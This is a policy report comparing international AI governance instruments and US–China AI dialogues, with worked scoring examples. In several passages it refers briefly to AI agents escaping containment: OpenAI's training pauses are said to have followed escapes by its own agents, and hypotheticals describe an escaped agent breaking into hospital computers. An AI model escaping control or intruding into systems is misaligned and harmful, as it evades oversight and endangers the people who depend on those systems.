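Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly before about a third of states have accepted it. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They add that it matters which states accept the norm. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, although they had some of the largest stockpiles. A third of the UN's members is about 64 states, and that many could accept an AI norm without including a country where anyone trains a frontier model.

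Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain why norms are hard to predict. Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to publish their safety test results. One will publish regardless, another will publish if one other developer already has, another if two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up publishing. But if the developer who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first developer publishes and nobody follows. Nine of the ten have the same attitudes in both cases, so a failed norm doesn't prove that most developers opposed it.

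Reputation is only one reason to conform to a norm. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, explains that norm-setting bodies put pressure on states, but also give them a place to find compromises and can set informal standards while treaty talks are stuck. Shared definitions help even without pressure. If regulators in Seoul and Brussels mean the same thing by "serious incident", they can compare their figures. Coordination can also make a norm nearly self-enforcing. For example, once most customers ask for test results in one format, a developer that uses another has to do the work twice.

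A company gains customers if it carries on while its rivals slow down. Norms of restraint should therefore spread less easily than norms about definitions and test formats, although restraint would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

### What would show that a norm had worked

Signatures show only that governments were willing to sign. To estimate a norm's leverage, researchers can compare signatories with other states. Suppose a declaration asks governments to set up offices to test frontier models. Over two years, the share of signatories with such an office rises from 10% to 40%, while the share of other states rises from 5% to 20%. The apparent effect is

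(40 − 10) − (20 − 5) = 15 percentage points.

This assumes that signatories would have changed as much as the other states if they hadn't signed. If they signed because they were already planning an office, 15 is too high. But if some of the other states copied the signatories, 15 is too low, because the comparison subtracts change that the norm caused.

What people say when they break a norm is also evidence, since norms, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out, leave a trail of justifications. A government that denies breaking a norm or makes excuses at least accepts that others expect compliance, while one that openly calls the norm foolish does not. The most convincing evidence would be a government or company that gave up something valuable, cited the norm as its reason, and stuck to its decision after the publicity had faded.

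The Bletchley summit arguably passed part of this test. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute on the summit's opening day, and Japan and others set up similar bodies over the following months. The summit probably gave officials a deadline, though Washington was already working on AI safety. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name but kept the institute open.

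### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Adherents | Content | Follow-up | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 at the revision, including the EU | Five principles, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments | The OECD tracks national policies | Non-binding |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 member states at the time | Human rights and ethics, with objections to social scoring and mass surveillance | Reports by governments and assessments of their readiness | Non-binding |
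| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Serious risks from the most capable models | Further summits and an international scientific report | Non-binding |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Evidence on AI's risks and benefits, excluding military uses | Regular reports, with meetings planned for 2026 and 2027 | Created by a General Assembly resolution; findings bind nobody |
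| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States; few have ratified | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | A conference of the parties | A treaty, binding on parties once in force |

Most OECD members are wealthy democracies. Groups of like-minded countries can move quickly because their members already agree on much, as *International AI Institutions* notes, but their agreements may change little for the same reason. The OECD's principles did spread beyond its members in June 2019, when the G20, which includes China, endorsed a set based on them.

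UNESCO's text has the most adherents, but adherence can mean little. China joined the consensus against using AI for mass surveillance and still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The summits since Bletchley have drawn more countries but focused less on catastrophic risk. About 60 countries and organisations signed the statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits, which are easier to agree on than limits. Companies also made pledges at some of these summits, most notably in Seoul.

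The UN panel is supposed to give governments a common set of facts about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does on climate. *International AI Institutions* cites two objections to this model, which scholars raised before the UN panel existed. One is that the IPCC built on almost two decades of international scientific assessments, whereas experts still disagree about some of AI's basic risks. The other is that climate scientists have plentiful data, while researchers who study digital technology often can't get the data they need. The panel can't force a developer to hand over test results. The United States also voted against appointing its members in February 2026, which makes voluntary help from American companies less likely.

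The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table, but it binds only the signatories that ratify it. For a state, ratifying usually means getting approval from its parliament and checking that its laws comply. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU signed as a bloc, so a delay in Brussels holds up 27 of the Council's 46 members. Governments that already have suitable laws gain little by hurrying, while those that lack them would have to pass some.

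Ratification may not change much for companies either. Each state can apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with their risks by "other appropriate measures". The treaty also exempts national security activities and excludes national defence. Negotiators made these concessions to attract countries such as the United States, which signed in September 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified.

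### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and reports that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

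According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the Geneva talks as specialised work on security risks, while Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to keep meeting when the talks produce little, but also to suspend them over an unrelated dispute.

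Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Both countries signed the G20's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies shortly before their September talks, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

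Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) recorded that on 24 September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and expected no guardrails from his summit with Xi. A day later, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The American one calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange is due "by November", while the Chinese one calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "in November".

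The names differ partly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the American text in that sense could decide that a fault in an ordinary chatbot was not an incident, while a Chinese colleague expected a call about it. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

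In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access alone would be a likely reason for Washington or Beijing to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers in Chengdu, the break-in might not meet Chan's threshold until the hospital's systems failed.

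Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States relies on state laws under which developers report to state officials, so the federal government could learn about the hospital incident from the news or from Beijing. A working channel needs a domestic reporting rule, a common threshold and staff who can judge a technical report, and the two presidents have announced none of these.

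IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries also agree on shared definitions, exchange information routinely and jointly review incidents afterwards. It argues from precedent that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Shared definitions should come first, because the other three tasks depend on them.

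### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Technical coordination of this kind should be the easiest to agree on, but it still requires some openness. Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

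Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington released its new chip rule. Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In a Fox News interview, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules and would work on them together (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*). The following day, he announced that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

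These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a president can reject global regulation and still want a bilateral deal. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

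Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely because Beijing could see a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, had already suggested at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump's change of language between September and November still matters. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, a norm of joint restraint has begun to emerge, but neither government has yet given up anything for it.

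### The Wassenaar Arrangement as a test case

A non-binding agreement can have strong effects if governments write it into national law. Governments founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, most EU countries and Russia, but not China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites it alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as a model for controlling AI computing power. Unlike those regimes, Wassenaar has no inspectors, and members decide for themselves whether to license an export.

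Members' experts propose changes to the common lists, and the members adopt them at an annual meeting only if nobody objects. Each government then writes the changes into its own law, which turns a shared expectation among governments into a legal duty for exporters. In December 2021, the members agreed to control software for designing an advanced type of transistor. The US Commerce Department added that control to its regulations in August 2022, and an American company that ignored it could face prosecution.

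The lists also influence countries outside the group. Israel has never joined, but it incorporates Wassenaar's list of goods with both civilian and military uses into its export law. India aligned its controls with the lists before joining in 2017. These cases are better evidence of influence than founding members' conduct, since many of those members had restricted similar exports together during the Cold War and would probably have continued anyway.

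National adoption can also be slow. In 2013, Wassenaar added software for breaking into computers to its control list. When the United States proposed matching rules in 2015, security researchers objected that the wording would cover tools they used to find and report flaws. Wassenaar's members narrowed the list entry in 2017, and the United States did not publish its rule until 2021. The delay prevented a clumsy rule from hampering defenders, but other countries had restricted these exports much earlier.

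Russia's veto has caused a more serious deadlock. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many proposed additions to the Wassenaar control list. Other members have responded by adopting controls outside the group. In September 2024, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and eased exports to countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and Britain. A year later, the EU updated its own list to include technologies that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt.

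Wassenaar's members have therefore kept coordinating their export lists even though they can no longer agree on new ones. They achieved most when they already saw the same danger and needed a common definition of what to control. An AI body that included both the United States and China and required unanimity would probably get stuck sooner, because each would have a veto and they are each other's main competitor. A smaller group could agree faster, but it would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

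### Public calls to slow development

People inside the industry tried to create a norm of restraint in 2026. Employees appealed for slower AI development in a letter in July, and the heads of several laboratories followed in September. Employees can't set a company's release dates, but skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their disapproval can hurt an employer more than an outsider's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and made the same commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a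 model over safety and security concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Trump rejected the idea, and after meeting Xi later that month he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

Amodei, Altman and Musk run three of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's explorer, and their support for slowing down is impressive because it could cost them money. But a company commits to little by agreeing that everyone should slow down if it will do so only when everyone else does. In Granovetter's terms, no company has volunteered to slow down first. Conduct has changed on outside evaluators, where companies did go first, with OpenAI's limited assessments beginning in November. OpenAI's training pauses are weaker evidence for the norm, because one came before Amodei's essay and both followed escapes by its own agents.

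Competition law could also be an obstacle, since rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Governments could remove that obstacle, but Trump would first have to accept that slowing down is sometimes right. Chinese developers would also need a reason to join such an agreement.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what AI governance would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), report that more than 80% expected it to be fragmented. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. The experts saw a US–China agreement as the most likely route to binding rules, though Brandt and Segal call this a dim prospect that would leave out most of the world.

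More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The attack on Hugging Face is an early, small test of that view. Within three months, it had contributed to questions from Brussels and new restrictions at OpenAI, but it had not produced a binding international rule, though a deadlier accident might.

The survey records opinions, so it can't show what any dialogue or declaration has achieved. Foreign-policy experts may also think of great-power treaties more readily than of technical standards. Their answers are still useful to a diplomat deciding where to focus, since few of the experts expect a single global system soon.

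### Enforcement, reach and durability of norms

A government that ignores the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation or a summit declaration may face criticism and, in some cases, a request for a progress report, but no official can fine it. The Council of Europe convention creates legal duties for its parties but has no international court that can fine them. Wassenaar's rules carry strong penalties only where a member has put them into national law, and enforcement then depends on that country's prosecutors.

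Norm-setting has wide reach by number of signatures. UNESCO's text covers nearly every government and could in principle help a job applicant whose country has no AI law. But we don't know how many governments changed what they do, so the share that evades it is unknown and may be very large. For catastrophic risk, agreement among the US, China and a handful of companies matters more than the other 190 signatures. The US and China have a dialogue, but they have not agreed on any conduct to follow.

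Texts and forums differ greatly in durability. The OECD Principles have survived two changes of American president, partly because following them requires so little. The Geneva dialogue ended after one change of president, and either government could end the successor dialogue by declining to schedule another meeting. Shared definitions would be harder to lose, because American and Chinese engineers who had spent two years classifying incidents the same way could continue to do so after their governments stopped talking.

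## How one mechanism strengthens, replaces or weakens another

When the United States copies an entry from the Wassenaar list into its export regulations, American law adds penalties for violations. Scoring the agreement or the law alone therefore leaves out their combined effect.

Shaffer and Pollack describe three relations between hard and soft law. Two instruments are alternatives when a government can choose one in place of the other, complements when people use one to build on the other, and antagonists when people use one to undermine the other. Earlier scholars had mostly ignored antagonists. Shaffer and Pollack also point out that a law's effect depends on how states and companies use it, so complements can become antagonists when somebody finds a new use for one of them.

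### How company thresholds entered the law

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, and nine of those policies set capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Within about two years, European and Californian rules had adopted capability thresholds from company policies.

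Risk tiers based on capabilities entered European AI governance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so there is always a further threshold to watch for. Company policies with similar tiers came first, and developers attended dedicated workshops during the drafting, so the policies very likely had some influence, although the resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed the idea.

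The idea of a code started as an alternative to legislation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models behind chatbots and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The AI Act ended up with both legal duties for providers and a code that describes how to meet them.

Signing the Code is optional and does not replace those duties. Under Article 55, as published by activeMind.legal, providers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts by assuming that it complies. The Code gives no such presumption, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had kept every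 commitment in the Code and still broken the law.

Signing the Code mainly changes how the European Commission treats a company. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers must report what they do instead, and the Commission expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

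The European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to take Code commitments into account when they set a fine, but it does not list breaking the Code as a ground for one. A signatory that drops a safeguard can therefore be fined only if it has also infringed the Act, though it loses its easiest way to show compliance. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Even companies that disliked regulation had a reason to help draft the code. *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* (ai-act-law.eu) explains that the Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been finished in time.

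California's SB 53 gives company policies legal force more directly. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. If it departs from its own framework, it breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. It also may not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework.

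Developers, however, not the state, choose the thresholds. A developer can loosen one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have used this process to drop its promise to pause, even if the promise had been in its California framework. But Anthropic had published a separate framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

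California requires every large developer to follow its own framework, but lets the developer write it. A developer that copied the European Code's measures into that framework would be promising to meet a standard that independent experts had drafted and a court could enforce, even though signing the Code itself is voluntary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes this easier because it draws mainly on the Code, and also on SB 53 and the company policies. A developer's lawyers may still prefer their own wording, since a vaguer framework is harder to break.

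CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate what people around the world will come to expect of frontier developers. That influence could make future editions harder to negotiate. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law can "harden" when it becomes linked to binding rules, and lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and companies that expect the next edition to affect their fines have good reason to contest its wording.

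### The OECD's definition of an AI system

A definition can also pass from soft law into hard law. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The new version says that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, adds "content" to the list of outputs, and no longer requires humans to have defined the objectives. Very similar wording appears in the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, Colorado's 2024 act and SB 53. These legislators copied the text instead of referring to the OECD's current definition, so a later revision doesn't change a statute until its legislature amends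 it. The 2021 federal act, for example, kept the older wording after the 2023 revision.

The OECD's definition of an AI system imposes no duties on its own, but when a statute uses it, it helps determine which products the statute's duties cover. Legislators would have written definitions without the OECD. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, for example, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The OECD's leverage therefore comes from making the definitions in different laws more similar. A company that sells in both the EU and California can draw up one inventory of its AI systems instead of two, though it must still check which duties apply to each system.

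### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

Companies presented the commitments they made to the White House in 2023 as a stopgap until legislation passed. Sceptics think such pledges delay legislation, because a legislator who can point to a pledge feels less urgency and a company has reason to promise just enough to make a bill look unnecessary.

The rival view is that pledges prepare the way for law by giving drafters wording that companies have already tried and showing which duties are practical. A company that already pays for safety tests may also want a law that makes its competitors pay for them. Shaffer and Pollack found a related disagreement among legal scholars. Some see soft law as a step towards binding rules or a fallback when negotiations fail, while others think it is often preferable in its own right.

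Events in Washington mostly fit the sceptics' view. President Biden issued an executive order about three months after the first pledges, but his successor revoked it. By December 2026, more than three years after those pledges, Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. The pledges may have contributed to that, but so may a closely divided Congress and, from 2025, a president who opposed most AI regulation.

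In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire an auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main complaint was that it singled out the most expensive models, so developers' voluntary pledges probably didn't decide the outcome. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that several leading ones already had.

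California turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty 26 months after the White House commitments, which fits the claim that pledges prepare for legislation. But the stricter bill failed, and the one closer to existing practice passed. Pledges may make a law more likely but also weaker, by persuading legislators that what companies already do is a reasonable standard.

In September 2024, several AI companies promised the White House that they would help prevent AI-generated sexual images of real people. Eight months later, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. The pledge didn't prevent legislation, but this case is also poor evidence that the pledge helped bring about the law, because senators had introduced the bill before the companies made the pledge.

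An experiment would provide better evidence than a sequence of events about whether voluntary pledges weaken support for statutes. Researchers could ask state legislators whether they support a bill on safety testing, after telling a random half of them that companies have already promised to test. If support were 60% among those who hadn't heard about the pledge and 50% among those who had, hearing about it would have lowered support by ten percentage points. Legislators may vote differently from how they answer a survey, so researchers should also examine lobbying records. If companies repeatedly announced pledges just before a vote and then cited them as a reason to reject the bill, that would suggest they were using pledges to block legislation.

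Researchers could also test the preparation claim by comparing subjects. If laws arrived sooner on the eight subjects of the 2023 commitments than on similar subjects without a pledge, that would support the claim. The support would be weaker if officials had sought pledges only where a law was already likely.

The White House accord's minimum standards are due soon after the new Congress meets. Members may copy them into a bill or cite them as a reason to delay legislation.

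### Chip controls and safety talks

Shaffer and Pollack expect states to use legal instruments against each other when they have a motive, because they disagree sharply over who gains from a rule, and an opportunity, because several international forums deal with the same subject. When states disagree little, overlapping forums mostly cause coordination problems.

Scholars often analyse cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would benefit from a deal but each fears that the other will cheat. Monitoring and penalties can help deter cheating. Shaffer and Pollack object that this model leaves out conflicts over how to share the benefits. The United States and China would both gain from an early warning about an escaped AI agent, so they have little to dispute on that issue. A joint limit on computing power for training would be much harder to agree on, because it could preserve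 the American lead, and Beijing would probably want access to chips in return.

The US government has used chip controls as a bargaining tool. In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction on Nvidia's H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. That November, after Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, the Commerce Department put a one-year hold on a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended some of its new limits on rare-earth exports.

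Those bargains may have been worthwhile, but they weaken the controls as a long-term policy. Chinese buyers have reason to wait for the next deal. The Dutch and Japanese governments have asked their own companies to give up sales, and they may be less willing to do so again if Washington treats its restrictions as something to trade.

Export controls can also weaken safety cooperation. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent escapes from a data centre in Malaysia and breaks into an American hospital. Engineers investigating together would want to know which model was responsible and what hardware it ran on. Reporting the hardware could also reveal to the Commerce Department that the developer was renting more computing power than the November 2026 rule allows. The developer would therefore have good reason to leave out the hardware or report nothing, even if both governments wanted the US–China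 incident channel to work.

Export controls and cooperation can coexist, as they did during the Cold War. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while Washington and its allies were restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. Controls may even encourage a rival to negotiate, because it can ask for them to be eased. But American satellites could count Soviet missile silos without Soviet help, whereas a report about an AI incident depends much more on the developer's candour.

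American officials could promise not to use incident reports in export-control cases. The promise would protect some smugglers, and Beijing might not believe it. It still seems worth considering for a narrow set of dangerous incidents, because an early warning could matter more than one extra prosecution.

### Value alone and value added

A tool's value alone is what it would achieve if nothing else were in place. Its value added is what it achieves on top of the tools a government already has. If v(S) is the result of a set of tools S, and ∅ is the empty set, the two values of a tool t are

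value alone = v({t}) − v(∅)

value added = v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S).

Suppose developers release 100 models, and a government wants as many as possible to get a good safety test. A good test requires a developer that is willing to test and knows how to do it well. With no governance mechanisms in place, developers are willing to test ten of the models, and half of those tests are good, so five models get a good test.

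Suppose a statute already makes developers willing to test 80 models, and half of those tests are good. The government can now add a second law with larger fines, a company pledge, or a shared testing standard. The law and the pledge would make developers willing to test more models. The standard would not, but it would raise the share of good tests from 50% to 90%, increasing their number from 40 to 72.

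| Tool | Good tests with this tool alone | Value alone | Good tests with this tool and the statute | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second law | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 25 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 5 |
| Pledge | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 15 | 84 × 0.5 = 42 | 2 |
| Testing standard | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 4 | 80 × 0.9 = 72 | 32 |

The testing standard has the least effect on its own but adds the most to the statute, because it fixes the problems that remain under the statute. The second law and the pledge mostly put pressure on developers who are already willing to comply.

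The statute contributes more than the standard. Together they raise the number of good tests from 5 to 72, a gain of 67. The statute alone would have added 35 and the standard alone 4, so the remaining 28 depend on having both. If the government repealed the statute because developers now had an excellent standard, good tests would fall from 72 to 9.

Dividing the credit between the two tools is partly a matter of convention. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each tool adds over every order in which the government could have introduced them. The statute adds 35 if it comes first and 63 if it comes second, an average of 49. The standard adds 4 if it comes first and 32 if it comes second, an average of 18. These averages are useful for dividing credit for past results, but a government choosing its next tool should use value added.

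The same numbers show when a pledge is worth having even if it delays legislation. Suppose the government doesn't yet have the statute but has a 50% chance of passing it. Without the pledge, it can expect

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 good tests.

If the pledge lowers the chance of a statute to q, the government can expect

42q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 22q,

which is better than 22.5 as long as q is above about 11%. On these assumptions the pledge would have to destroy most of the statute's prospects before it did more harm than good. But the calculation assumes that companies keep the pledge for as long as the statute would have lasted. If they would abandon it after a year or two, a much smaller fall in the statute's chances would make the pledge a bad bargain.

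The ranking of the tools therefore depends on the conditions a government starts with. The EU can already fine model providers, so a reliable way to test models may be worth more to it than a higher maximum fine. The same testing method would achieve much less in a country where developers are not required to test and have little desire to do so.

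## Scoring and ranking the mechanisms: a worked example

To show how a ranking works, the table scores one instrument from each layer: the American licence rules for AI chips, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, frontier developers' safety policies, and the OECD AI Principles. Each gets a score from 0 to 4 for enforcement authority, reach and durability, as things stood in early December 2026. The scores are this report's own illustration, and other people could defend different ones.

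| Instrument | Enforcement | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | 4: prosecutors bring criminal cases, and one exporter paid the maximum fine | 2: the rules govern one input, and smugglers supplied perhaps a third of the computing power in China | 1: the executive can withdraw them alone |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3: the Commission can evaluate models and fine providers, but so far it has only asked questions | 3: the Act binds the leading American developers, but misses some Chinese developers and some internal use | 3: the European Parliament and most member governments must agree to a change |
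| Company safety policies | 1: companies judge themselves and face public criticism | 3: most frontier developers have a policy, though they don't all keep to it equally well | 0: a company can rewrite its policy overnight |
| OECD AI Principles | 0: no government has to answer for ignoring them | 4: 47 adherents, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version | 3: many governments must agree to a change |

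Some scores were close calls. Company policies, for example, fit two descriptions on the reach scale: "a few organisations that chose to join" (1) and "most relevant actors" (3), because there are only a few frontier developers. Prabhakar and colleagues tell evaluators to choose the highest description that the evidence supports as a whole, so company policies score 3.

The scores for the OECD Principles are the least certain. Critics can criticize a government that ignores the principles, which might justify a 1 for enforcement, but the principles are so general that it is hard to show that anyone has violated them. The 4 for reach is an upper limit because it is based on signatures, with nothing subtracted for evasion.

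### What the weights do

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Chip controls get (4 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2.33, the AI Act 3.00, company policies 1.33 and the OECD Principles 2.33.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that equal weights in an average are still weights, not a neutral default, and that people often use them because they lack evidence or can't agree on anything better. It also points out that weights in an average determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another, although most people think of them as measures of importance. With equal weights, one step of enforcement raises the average by the same amount as one step of reach. A regulator that starts prosecuting offenders therefore gains as much as one that extends its rule from most companies to nearly all of them.

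Suppose enforcement has weight w, and reach and durability share the rest equally, so each has (1 − w)/2. The scores become:

- chip controls: 4w + 3(1 − w)/2 = 1.5 + 2.5w
- AI Act: 3w + 6(1 − w)/2 = 3
- company policies: w + 3(1 − w)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5w
- OECD Principles: 0 + 7(1 − w)/2 = 3.5 − 3.5w

Chip controls overtake the AI Act when 1.5 + 2.5w > 3, which means w > 0.6. The OECD Principles lead when 3.5 − 3.5w > 3, which means w < 1/7 (about 14%). The AI Act leads when w is between 1/7 and 0.6.

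Chip controls rank first only if enforcement gets more than one and a half times the combined weight of reach and durability. The OECD Principles rank first only if reach gets more than three times the weight of enforcement. Both weightings seem extreme, though a prosecutor might choose the first and a diplomat the second. Chip controls and the OECD Principles change places at w = 1/3, which is why they tie when the weights are equal.

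Weights can matter even more when there are many options. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for good packages of measures against harms from generative AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation alone, and these can form 2³¹ packages, or just over two billion. A package's score was

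(weight × harm reduction) − (weight × cost) + (weight × public support).

When the three weights were balanced, a computer search picked a few cheap and popular actions. When harm reduction counted most, it picked large and varied packages. A language model estimated the harm reduction by rating stories about the future, so the experiment is poor evidence about which policies work. But only the weights changed between the two searches.

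### Whether durability is a virtue

So far a rule has earned points for being hard to withdraw. A government that isn't sure its rule is a good idea might prefer one that is easy to withdraw, and would replace the durability score with 4 minus that score. It could also leave durability out and average the other two criteria.

| Instrument | Durability is a virtue | Durability left out | Easy withdrawal is a virtue |
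|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Company safety policies | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| OECD AI Principles | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Without durability in the score, chip controls and the AI Act tie for first place and the other two tie for last. The AI Act's lead in the original ranking therefore comes entirely from being harder to repeal. If being easy to withdraw raises a mechanism's score instead, chip controls lead and the AI Act falls to third, behind company policies.

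Criteria with the same weight can differ in how much they influence a ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examined six composite indices, including two popular university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched each variable's actual influence on the result. In the original ranking, durability accounts for about 70% of the variation in the four averages, measured by squared correlation, while enforcement accounts for about 20% and reach for none. Reach varies little among these four instruments, and the ones with more of it have weaker enforcement, so the two partly cancel out. This explains the table, but four cases are too few to draw conclusions about AI governance in general.

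Subtracting durability from 4 also takes no account of who can withdraw the rule. An American president who drops a chip control that has backfired may help the public, but a developer that drops a safeguard because it was about to delay a product helps the company the policy was supposed to restrain. It is therefore hard to justify giving company policies full marks for easy withdrawal. If they scored 0 on this criterion whether it rewarded durability or easy withdrawal, their average would stay at 1.33 and they would remain last.

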